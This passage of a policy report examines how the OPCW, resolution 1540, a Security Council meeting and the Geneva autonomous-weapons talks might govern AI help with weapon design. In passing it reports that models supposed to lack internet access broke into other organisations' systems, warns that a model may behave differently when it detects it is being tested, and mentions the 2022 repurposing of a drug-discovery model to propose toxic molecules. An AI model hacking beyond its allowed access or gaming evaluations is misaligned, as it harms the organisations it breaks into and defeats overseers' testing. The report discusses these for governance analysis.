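The OPCW cannot fine or prosecute a company that helps a government like Assad's, so that falls to national courts. In 2019, a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of sending chemicals to Syria without the required licences. The case depended on shipments that customs officers could trace, and they would have nothing comparable to trace if a company had only supplied advice.

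Russia's case shows how little the OPCW can do about a powerful member. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. They used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. Both victims survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but had no mandate to name the culprit. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers, but Russia denies involvement and will not extradite them. Western governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats.

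The schedules did not list Novichok agents at the time. The parties agreed in 2019 to add them, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent that was still not on the list. Navalny survived but died in prison in 2024, and in February 2026 five European governments concluded that the cause was epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that chemists can also make. The Director-General replied that using any toxic chemical to kill is a breach, whatever its origin. The list, however, will always lag behind inventive chemists, and AI could widen the gap. A developer that blocked only questions about listed chemicals would miss questions about some of the most dangerous ones.

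The OPCW has not formally determined who carried out these poisonings. Its attribution team may investigate only Syria, and the parties would have to decide on any other country case by case. The same limit applies in Ukraine, where the OPCW has confirmed a riot-control agent in battlefield samples without naming those responsible. Money is also a constraint. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

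### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW's main work on AI has been a study by a group of 15 experts that its Director-General set up for 2025. The group met in The Hague and Shanghai, and its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March. The experts concluded that AI tools are already changing chemistry in ways that matter for the treaty, and that some could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals.

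The experts also identified a weakness in how governments look for weapons programmes. Governments rely partly on watching who buys chemicals and equipment, but someone who designs a molecule with AI and sends the order to a remote automated laboratory may never handle either. The signs of misuse would appear in digital records, for example as unusual patterns of questions to a chemistry platform.

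The 16 recommendations are modest, and none would require a developer to declare anything or admit an inspector. Half concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations or train inspectors. Others would have the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, warn those companies about the risks, and work with governments on a list of warning signs.

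An advisory group could reasonably stop there, because the OPCW cannot create new duties for companies without its member states. Those states have mostly discussed AI as something to share. In September 2026, China hosted a four-day workshop in Hangzhou for nearly 50 participants from 31 countries. A Chinese vice minister offered to develop AI "public goods" that would support the ban and to help developing countries catch up (Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026)). The European Union and Britain are funding an OPCW competition for research on how AI could help the organisation, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*.

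### What inspectors could check at an AI company

Much of the chemical treaty's legal design would work for AI. A new agreement could forbid helping anyone design weapons, require criminal laws that cover companies, require licences for the riskiest activities and restrict trade with countries that don't join. It could also protect business secrets, which AI companies would certainly demand. The OPCW still withholds the name of one of the eight countries that declared stockpiles, calling it only "a State Party" in its annual report.

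The convention's measurements are much harder to copy for AI. A chemical plant stays in one place, where inspectors can compare what goes in with what comes out and take samples from the pipes. A model's answers have no weight and leave only records at the site, and the same model can help a thousand students and one person planning a poisoning in the same minute. Quantity is also a weaker guide to danger, because a single good answer could be a threat while a few tonnes of an ordinary solvent are not.

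Researchers have nevertheless proposed several ways to verify what AI developers do. Most start with computing power, because it is the part of AI most like a chemical plant. Companies could declare every data centre above a certain size, and inspectors could check the declarations against satellite images and electricity use. Governments could also track advanced chips from the factory onwards, as they already try to do for some exports. Only a few companies make these chips, so the chips should be easier to track than chemicals. Both measures could expose a secret site large enough to train a leading model, but neither would detect weapon-design assistance, because the chips look the same from outside whatever question the model is answering.

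Inspectors would learn more from training records. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of a model during training, while the developer kept a record of the data and methods. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training to check the record. This might reveal that a company had trained a larger model than it admitted, or had used data that a treaty prohibited. It would be a poor way to judge whether the finished model helps with weapons, because a model can learn a great deal of chemistry from ordinary textbooks.

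All three methods would also miss small specialised models. The OPCW's experts cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then proposed tens of thousands of molecules it predicted would be highly toxic. The work took less than six hours on the company's own server, so no plausible rule about large data centres would have covered it. Nobody made the molecules, and predicting toxicity is still far from having a weapon.

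Outside testing is the most direct check on what a model can do. Specialists ask it for help with chemical weapons, before and after release, and judge whether the answers would be useful. Britain's AI Security Institute already does this kind of work, and the European Union has its own powers to evaluate models. But testers can try only a sample of questions, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Testers also need to know that the version they tested is the one on sale, and Shavit's snapshots could help them check. Even a perfect test would not show whether a model had actually helped anyone with a chemical weapon.

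To find cases where a model actually helped with weapon design, somebody has to look at what users asked. A treaty could require developers to keep records for a fixed period, report suspected weapons work to a national authority and let inspectors audit how well they comply. That would be fairly close to what the chemical industry already accepts. But users' conversations can contain private medical details, which factory production figures do not, and few people would want foreign inspectors reading them. Inspectors could look only at flagged cases and test questions planted by the authority, although they would then depend on the developer's system to flag the right cases. And if a user downloads a model and runs it at home, the developer has no records to inspect.

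Mauricio Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments should combine several independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They cautioned that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attacker. Protecting whistleblowers may be the most practical of these methods, because defectors exposed the scale of the Soviet biological programme.

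For a ban on weapon-design assistance, testing and audited records look more useful than counting chips, though chips are easier to count. A treaty limited to data centres could work as intended and still detect no such assistance. A broader treaty would take time to negotiate. Negotiators in Geneva worked on the chemical convention from 1980 to 1992, and the convention came into force five years later.

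## The Security Council: the 2026 proposal for a ban and the precedent of resolution 1540

The Security Council can bind every country much faster than a treaty conference can. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked it to make all states outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups, and seven months later it did so in resolution 1540. In September 2026 Amodei proposed to the Council a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Resolution 1540 already required governments to punish anyone who helps a terrorist make such weapons.

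### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Security Council's monthly rotating presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting of ministers on the most advanced AI models. The Council had discussed AI several times before, most recently in an informal dialogue on 2 September, according to *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the same centre, notes that the ministers' meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

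Some governments do not think the Security Council should deal with AI. In December 2025 four members of the Council (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a statement on AI that recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and security but took no position on how to govern the technology. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the careful wording to a division among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. In 2026 France argued in response that AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would make it a matter of international security.

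The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave a more immediate reason the following month in a Le Grand Continent article, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic that were supposed to have no internet access had broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every such case. These incidents involved hacking, so they are better evidence that developers can lose control of their models than that the models help people build weapons.

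Four people from outside government briefed the ministers. Amodei named two risks, misuse (for example by terrorists making biological weapons) and models that advance beyond their developers' control, and argued that both were too serious to leave to economic or technology ministries, as Stanciuc reports. He then made three proposals, which Xinhua lists:

- Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as the ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
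- Evaluation and verification systems, so that states could assess what the leading models can do and check that others are keeping their commitments.
- Common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter to global security.

The ban is the easiest of the three to put into a resolution, but it would be hard to enforce without the other two. It would burden Anthropic less than a careless competitor, since Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous biological capabilities. That doesn't make the ban a bad idea, but a government might reasonably ask what Anthropic would accept beyond its current practices.

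Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of threats. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design. He also called for licensing the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would affect developers more directly than anything the executives proposed, because a regulator could refuse or revoke a licence.

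Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the records of each step an AI agent takes. He was thinking of cyberattacks, but traces would also help someone investigating weapons work. Traces of weapons work could hardly be made public, since a complete record of a successful design project would also be instructions for repeating it. Of the four, Delangue was the most sceptical of alarm about AI. He warned against science-fiction imagery and wanted wider use of open-source AI, so that a few companies or countries would not hold all the power.

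### How the governments answered

The United States opposed new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*, Associated Press). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the Council's AI debate in September 2025, Kratsios had said that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). President Trump had repeated the message the day before the 2026 meeting (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

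China was friendlier to the UN but had its own conditions. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China as calling for shared global governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology, criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. Chinese companies release many of the best models that anyone can download, so a rule against releasing such models would affect them heavily.

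Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report from the meeting (尚 and 谭, 2026). Britain was much more receptive. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to make control of AI a central issue at the G20, the group of large economies, when Britain leads it in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards there. Even a sympathetic permanent member thus looked to the G20, which cannot issue binding orders but where the United States has no veto over the discussion.

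In these reports, no permanent member objected to a ban on AI-made biological weapons as such. The United States objected to a pause and to a new international structure, and Russia objected to controls set above the national level. A resolution requiring each state to pass its own law would avoid much of this disagreement, and the Council has adopted such a resolution before.

### What resolution 1540 requires

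Before 2004 the main weapons treaties dealt mostly with governments. Bush's proposal became more urgent that winter, when investigators exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. The network had sold uranium enrichment equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and given Libya drawings of a nuclear warhead. A Malaysian company made centrifuge parts for the network, and the police accepted that the company had not known what they were for.

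The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, under Chapter VII of the Charter. The United States and Russia were among the sponsors. The Council began the text by affirming that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security, the finding that Chapter VII requires. The resolution applies to "non-State actors", meaning people and organisations not acting under the lawful authority of any state.

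The first three operative paragraphs of resolution 1540 contain the main duties. Paragraph 1 limits what governments themselves do by forbidding states to provide "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also cover people who attempt these acts or who "participate in them as an accomplice, assist or finance them". The paragraph goes further than the Biological Weapons Convention, whose duty to prevent does not mention assistance, and it also binds the few countries that never joined the convention.

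Paragraph 3 requires states to control what the resolution calls related materials. They must account for these materials, secure and physically protect them, police their borders and control exports, with penalties for violations. The definition includes equipment and technology as well as substances. An item qualifies if it could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons and if it is covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or is on a state's national control list.

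Some governments disliked the method. Pakistan, then a Council member, argued that 15 countries should not legislate for the rest of the world, though it voted in favour. The sponsors assured critics that the resolution did not authorise enforcement action, which would need a new decision. The resolution passed because it lacked this authority, but the same limit makes it a weaker precedent.

A committee of all 15 Council members follows up on the resolution. A small group of experts helps it collect reports from governments, record which laws each country has, and put countries that need help in touch with others that can offer it. It is not a sanctions committee, and it does not investigate or prosecute violations. The Council set it up for two years and has extended it repeatedly, most recently until November 2032.

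Progress has been real but slow. The committee counted 65 states with laws against private involvement with these weapons in 2006 and about 140 in 2011. By 2022, fewer than ten UN members had never sent it a report. A country can be counted even if its laws omit some of the required offences or it lacks the police to enforce them. The Council has not sanctioned any state merely for failing to pass the laws. Even so, a binding order to every country produced dozens of new laws within a few years, a result few treaties can match.

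### Whether it already covers AI developers

Resolution 1540 is worded broadly enough to cover some of what a ban on AI help would forbid, although it does not mention software and was not written in 2004 with chat models in mind.

The clearest case is a government that runs its own model and knowingly lets a terrorist group use it to plan a biological weapon. This breaches paragraph 1 of resolution 1540 because it is a form of support. The Biological Weapons Convention is less clear about such help.

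For a private developer, paragraph 2 matters more. An AI company is a non-State actor, so every country must already have a law that punishes the company if it assists someone else's weapons project. Suppose a developer's staff see that a customer is using an AI agent to design a pathogen for an attack, and they leave the account open because the customer pays well. A country where that is not a crime has arguably failed to carry out the resolution, and it could fix this without a new rule about AI.

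Most cases would be less clear, because the company would not know about the weapon. Paragraph 2 does not require states to drop the usual requirement of knowledge or intent. A developer that released a model without testing it, and later learned that it had helped with an attack, would therefore probably not have "assisted" in the required sense. Its position would be close to that of the Malaysian factory. A state could choose to punish recklessness or negligence, but the resolution does not clearly oblige it to.

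Paragraph 3 could apply to the careless developer if a state put a biological design tool on its national control list. The tool would then become a related material, and the state would have to secure it and control its export. But each government writes its own list, and one that wanted to avoid regulating its AI industry could leave such tools off. They would then count as related materials only if an international arrangement already covered them.

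The resolution also covers only help given to private recipients. If an American company's model helped a foreign government's secret weapons programme, paragraph 2 would fit the case poorly, because the people helped would be acting under a state's authority. The treaties cover such help, but they have the weaknesses of the biological and nuclear agreements.

The Council has updated the system once in a way that bears on AI. Resolution 2325 of 2016 encouraged states, as appropriate, to control access to information and intangible transfers of technology that could contribute to these weapons. An intangible transfer involves no physical shipment. An emailed blueprint is one example, and a chat model's answer could easily count as another. The resolution also told the committee to take note of how private groups might exploit rapid advances in science. This wording does not oblige states to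 act, but it gives the committee enough authority to ask every government what it has done about AI developers. The committee works by consensus, so any permanent member could object, but adding a question to a report form is a much smaller step than adopting a new resolution.

Amodei's ban would repeat the convention if it forbade governments to use AI for biological weapons. Forbidding terrorists to do so would repeat resolution 1540, which already bans them from making the weapons by any method. The ban would change the law mainly if it required developers to test their models, watch for misuse, keep records and report suspicious work to the authorities, even before anyone knows that a customer is dangerous. Without these duties, it would still have symbolic value and might prompt parliaments to update old statutes, but it would change little about what the law requires of developers.

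### How an AI resolution could pass

Amodei could propose a ban, but only a government could submit it to the Security Council as a draft resolution. Britain or France could write the draft, and in practice the sponsor would show it to the other permanent members first, as the United States did with resolution 1540.

The resolution would need nine votes and no veto, but an abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. If all five permanent members voted yes, the sponsor would need only four of the ten elected members. If the United States, China and Russia abstained while Britain and France voted yes, the sponsor would need seven of the ten. Seven abstentions would defeat the draft without a veto. The sponsor would therefore need to convince the United States only that blocking the resolution was not worth the embarrassment of vetoing a ban on biological weapons, even if Washington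 did not think an AI resolution was a good idea.

That embarrassment would be considerable for the Trump administration, which pledged in 2025 to lead an effort to enforce the existing ban on these weapons. Since 2022 the General Assembly has also met to debate every veto, so the American ambassador would have to defend the vote before all 193 members. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, and Russia has ignored this sort of pressure many times, but the debate makes it more embarrassing to block a text that looks harmless.

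The more a resolution required, the harder it would be to reach agreement. The mildest version would require states to make sure that their laws under resolution 1540 cover help given through AI. A stronger one would also require them to make developers test powerful models and report suspected weapons work. The strongest would create an international body to check the tests or inspect the companies' records, but Kratsios's remarks appear to rule this out. China could object to any duty that only a company running its models on its own computers could carry out, and Russia could object to any standard written by foreigners.

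The Council can also order every state to freeze a particular company's assets and stop doing business with it, though it cannot fine the company. In 2009, one of its committees put the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, North Korea's main arms dealer, on a sanctions list. Being listed would be far worse for an AI developer that sells worldwide than most regulatory fines. But these committees normally decide by consensus, so the United States or China could keep its own companies off the lists.

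The veto would therefore matter more after a resolution passed than before. A permanent member could vote for a ban, fail to enforce it at home, and then block any investigation, listing or penalty that followed. It could also veto the renewal of the monitors' mandate, as Russia did in March 2024 with the expert panel that reported on violations of the sanctions against North Korea. The panel closed the next month.

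The sanctions themselves stayed in force, however, because they had no end date and repealing them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. A ban on AI help adopted without an expiry date would be almost impossible to repeal for the same reason, even if a later American or Chinese government regretted it. A careful sponsor would also propose a permanent mandate for the monitors, but the permanent members would probably refuse, since renewal dates are one of the ways they keep control.

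My guess would be worth little here, but the precedents point towards a short text that leaves enforcement to each country.

### Lewis's case against an agreement

James Lewis, writing for CEPA before the Council met, argued that several conditions for an international agreement on AI are missing. Governments have to see the same threat, as American and Soviet leaders did when the Cuban Missile Crisis gave them a common fear of nuclear war, which led to a generation of arms control. They also have to agree that the threat calls for action. Lewis thought that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that China believed it could manage the danger without pausing development.

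He also wanted few participants. Each additional country makes agreement harder, so the United Nations, with its large membership, is the wrong place to start. He was equally wary of giving company executives the same standing as governments, which he thought would turn negotiations into seminars. But an agreement without China would have little value, and China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. In talks on AI, it could propose a rule that covered paid services but not downloadable models, and American negotiators could try the reverse.

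Lewis thought a deal could take two forms. One was a political promise by the leaders of the United States, China and Russia not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, which he considered unlikely. The other was a set of technical thresholds, which nobody yet knows how to write. He suspected that people like blanket bans because they save the work of specifying the risk.

Some of this applies less to a Security Council resolution than to a new treaty. The Council has 15 of the UN's 193 members, and only five of them can block a text alone. The executives who spoke in September had no vote and took no part in any drafting. Resolution 1540 needed no technical thresholds because it defines the offence by the weapon rather than the tool. Lewis prefers amending the existing agreements, but that is hardly easier. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for years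 to agree on much smaller changes.

His point about a shared threat is harder to answer. The exposure of the Khan network showed governments that private people were selling weapon designs, and no comparable case involving AI has frightened the American, Chinese and Russian governments at the same time. The incidents of summer 2026 frightened some governments, but they involved AI agents breaking into computers, and a government can worry about that without being convinced that chat models help terrorists.

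The other objection that still holds is that compliance would be hard to verify. Lewis mentions the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. The United States bombed it in 1998 after a soil sample seemed to link it to weapons (nerve agent, according to American officials at the time), but the evidence turned out to be weak. If governments can misjudge a factory that they can photograph from space, they could also misjudge what a foreign developer's customers are doing. Amodei accepts in the second proposal, for evaluation and verification, that this problem needs solving, but the proposal does not solve it.

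### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made some progress outside the Council. President Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day of the meeting. Beforehand, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Borenstein and Peltz report. The Center on International Cooperation calls the result "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The deal is some evidence against Lewis's view that the administration would rather talk about trade, and it has the small number of participants he recommended.

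In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before test-launching long-range missiles. The agreement made it less likely that one side would mistake a test for an attack, though it did not remove any missiles. A similar notification channel for AI between two countries could reduce the risk of such a mistake when, for example, an agent from one breaks into a power company in the other and nobody is sure who sent it.

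The channel between Washington and Beijing would do less about weapon design. If an American model helped someone in China plan a biological attack, the case would fit Bessent's description of an incident that could affect national security, and a quick warning might save lives. But Washington could pass on the warning only if the developer had noticed and reported the problem. Such a channel also doesn't require either government to forbid anything or give either the right to examine the other's companies.

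Amodei, Altman and Bengio all asked in their briefings for some form of incident reporting, and the channel gives the two countries with the most advanced AI industries at least a basic version of it. If they used it for a few years without accusing each other of bad faith, a joint text at the Council would be more plausible.

### Where the proposal stands

Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press reported that any government put forward a draft ban at the September meeting. At the end of October, Barrot called the meeting a first step in an international effort at regulation that he said would take time but was irreversible. In the Council in November, France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, called for stronger international cooperation and rules on AI, according to *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle* (Kilani, 2026).

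Bonnafont warned about the use of AI to design ballistic missiles in the Middle East, which Amodei's proposal would not cover. Resolution 1540 covers missiles only if they are specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and only in private hands. The region's ballistic missile programmes belong mostly to governments, which would regard the missiles as ordinary weapons that they have every right to improve.

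## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing rules, without deciding whether the rules will be binding. The talks cover only what a finished weapon may do, not AI help with designing one. But they are the longest-running UN talks on military AI, so they give some idea of how slowly a ban on weapon-design assistance might move if governments negotiated it in the usual way.

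### A treaty in which any party can say no

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and India. Most of its rules about weapons are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other types. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two. Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol, which banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Blinding lasers were easier to ban than autonomous weapons, because they were a narrow type of weapon that few generals wanted.

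The 128 parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if none of them formally objects. Each party therefore has something close to the veto that five states hold in the Security Council. Parties rarely need to use it, because a delegation can say in advance what it will not accept, and the chair then removes that language from the draft.

Russia has used the consensus rule most openly. At the review conference in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia and others resisted, and the parties agreed only to more discussion. In March 2022, just after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda of the expert group on autonomous weapons, complaining that travel restrictions kept its experts away. The other delegations had to continue informally.

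In 2017 the parties replaced the early informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which adopts its reports by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The group's 2023 report added that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*).

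Later that year the parties told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same text. It also postponed the main disagreement for three years.

The group met formally for only 30 days in those three years. Its chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave the figure when he presented the result in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*).

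### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. On the last day, the chairman explained, according to United Nations transcripts, that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon meets the definition if the people planning an attack give it only a category of target, such as tanks, and it finds the targets itself, but not if they have picked the specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

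In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thinks the definition may cover more than governments intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may analyse the data, and any of several weapons may fire. Sari points out that the combination that counts as the weapon could then change from one attack to the next.

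The rest of the text follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which bans some systems and regulates the others. The first tier bans weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because they strike soldiers and civilians alike. The second allows other autonomous weapons on certain conditions. According to the chairman's summary, armies must exercise control and human judgment to keep within the law, must reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, and must be able to understand how it will behave and what effects it will have. There are also measures on responsibility and accountability.

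The first tier's ban partly repeats the law of war, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of that law, proposed going further. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to limit the others to attacking objects that are military by nature. An autonomous weapon could then attack a tank, but not a bridge that soldiers were using. States that see advantages in autonomous weapons would have had much more to lose under this proposal.

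The second tier is where new law could matter, but "control" can be interpreted broadly. Italy noted that people may exercise it directly or indirectly. Turkey put on record that the text does not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A soldier who approves each shot exercises control, and so perhaps does an officer who sets the area and the time limit and then stops supervising the weapon.

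Many governments were disappointed. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Switzerland and Panama also regretted omissions, though neither blocked the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the text did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but gave states enough to start negotiating. That seems fair, since after twelve years the parties had at least agreed on what they were discussing.

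### What the text asks of companies

The text would not directly bind a company. Earlier drafts came closer, with a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things, according to Austria's statement in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chairman deleted that paragraph in the final week. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Brazil expected later talks to return to the subject.

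Three remaining parts could affect companies indirectly:

- Design: the measures to reduce risk apply across a weapon's life cycle, and an army must be able to understand the weapon's use and effects. A government that took this seriously would write it into its contracts, and a supplier whose software behaved unpredictably might lose the sale.
- Weapons reviews: the text refers to legal reviews of new weapons, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires of its parties. The reviewers would need test results from the manufacturer. They might also need them from the developer of any AI model inside the weapon.
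- Accountability: Armenia welcomed the draft's reference to a responsible human chain of command and control. That points to commanders rather than engineers. France said after the adoption that the experts still had to work out how accountability would operate in practice.

Suppose an army buys a drone whose maker licensed an image-recognition model from an AI developer, and the drone kills a farmer it mistook for a soldier. The government might have to explain its weapons review, and the officer who launched the drone might face a court martial. The developer might lose the contract or face a lawsuit at home, but it would not have broken any rule in the Geneva text. Some developers' terms of use restrict military use of their models, but the text does not require this.

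An army can review a rifle once, but software is harder to review because a developer may update a model every month. The experts did not agree on when a modified system needs a new review, and France and the United States listed this among the unfinished topics. It may be one of the more important ones for companies, because a strict rule could delay every update until government lawyers and engineers approved it.

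Turkey tried to limit the consequences for industry in advance, stating that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This interpretation does not bind other governments, but it shows the resistance an inspector would face, since source code and training data are much of what an inspector would want to see. Armenia had wanted the text to address the transfer of autonomous military technology to other countries, but the revised draft did not.

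Sari's broad reading of the definition would affect more companies. A commercial data-analysis program that feeds information to an autonomous weapon might count as a component of that weapon, and a state might then have to review it under Article 36. The duty to review would still belong to the state, and neither Turkey nor the United States is a party to the Protocol.

Even on that reading, the definition does not cover help with weapon design. A program that picks out targets during an attack operates together with the weapon, but a chat model that helped an engineer shape a drone's wings does not, and neither does an agent that wrote the drone's software and then had no further role. The definition also excludes biological weapons, however much AI was used to develop them, unless they choose their own targets.

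### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 after overnight negotiations. The parties gave the expert group a mandate to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, but did not authorise treaty negotiations. They put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished, and the group will recommend one of the two, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

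This mandate goes a little further than the old one because the group now has to write an instrument, not just "elements" of one. But a state that opposes a treaty can take part in the drafting for two years, help soften the text, and still insist at the end that it be voluntary.

The United States preferred voluntary norms and was among the states that opposed a mandate for a binding treaty. In September its delegation had warmly praised the expert group's text and asked for a mandate of several years, more meeting days and specialist subgroups. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law. These requests are sensible if the aim is a careful text, but they would also suit a government in no hurry to finish one.

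Russia said more bluntly that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It believed that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and it expected these weapons to reduce civilian harm in war. It wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control, and it wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. It also raised procedural objections at the conference.

China said much less in September. It supported the continued development of rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2018 it had called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Such a ban would not restrict the design of these weapons, with or without AI help.

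India wanted the group to continue its deliberations with enough time, and to let states compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. It warned against stigmatising new technologies, impeding legitimate research, or creating parallel sets of rules in other forums.

On the other side, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them, slightly more than half of all parties. During the conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. France could have accepted a mandate to negotiate but did not insist on one, and Britain prioritized keeping everyone together.

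The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome of the talks "a significant step forward", while the Swissinfo report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) found only a minimal consensus. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The United Nations' target date for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons has passed. In October 2023, Secretary-General Guterres and the president of the ICRC asked governments to conclude one by 2026 (UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023)). PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that they renewed their appeal in August 2026 and said the risks had intensified.

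Even if the group finishes on time and everyone accepts a binding protocol at the end of 2028, states would still have to ratify it. The blinding-laser protocol took almost three years after its adoption to come into force. At the same pace, rules on autonomous weapons would take effect in 2031, seventeen years after the first meeting. Resolution 1540 was far quicker, but it dealt with private groups, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would limit states' own armed forces.

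A ban on AI help with biological weapons might not take seventeen years, since the main obstacle in Geneva has been that several powerful armies want autonomous weapons. But governments would again have to define a fast-changing technology, decide how much human oversight is enough, and agree on whether companies must open their code to outsiders.

### The General Assembly and the two presidents

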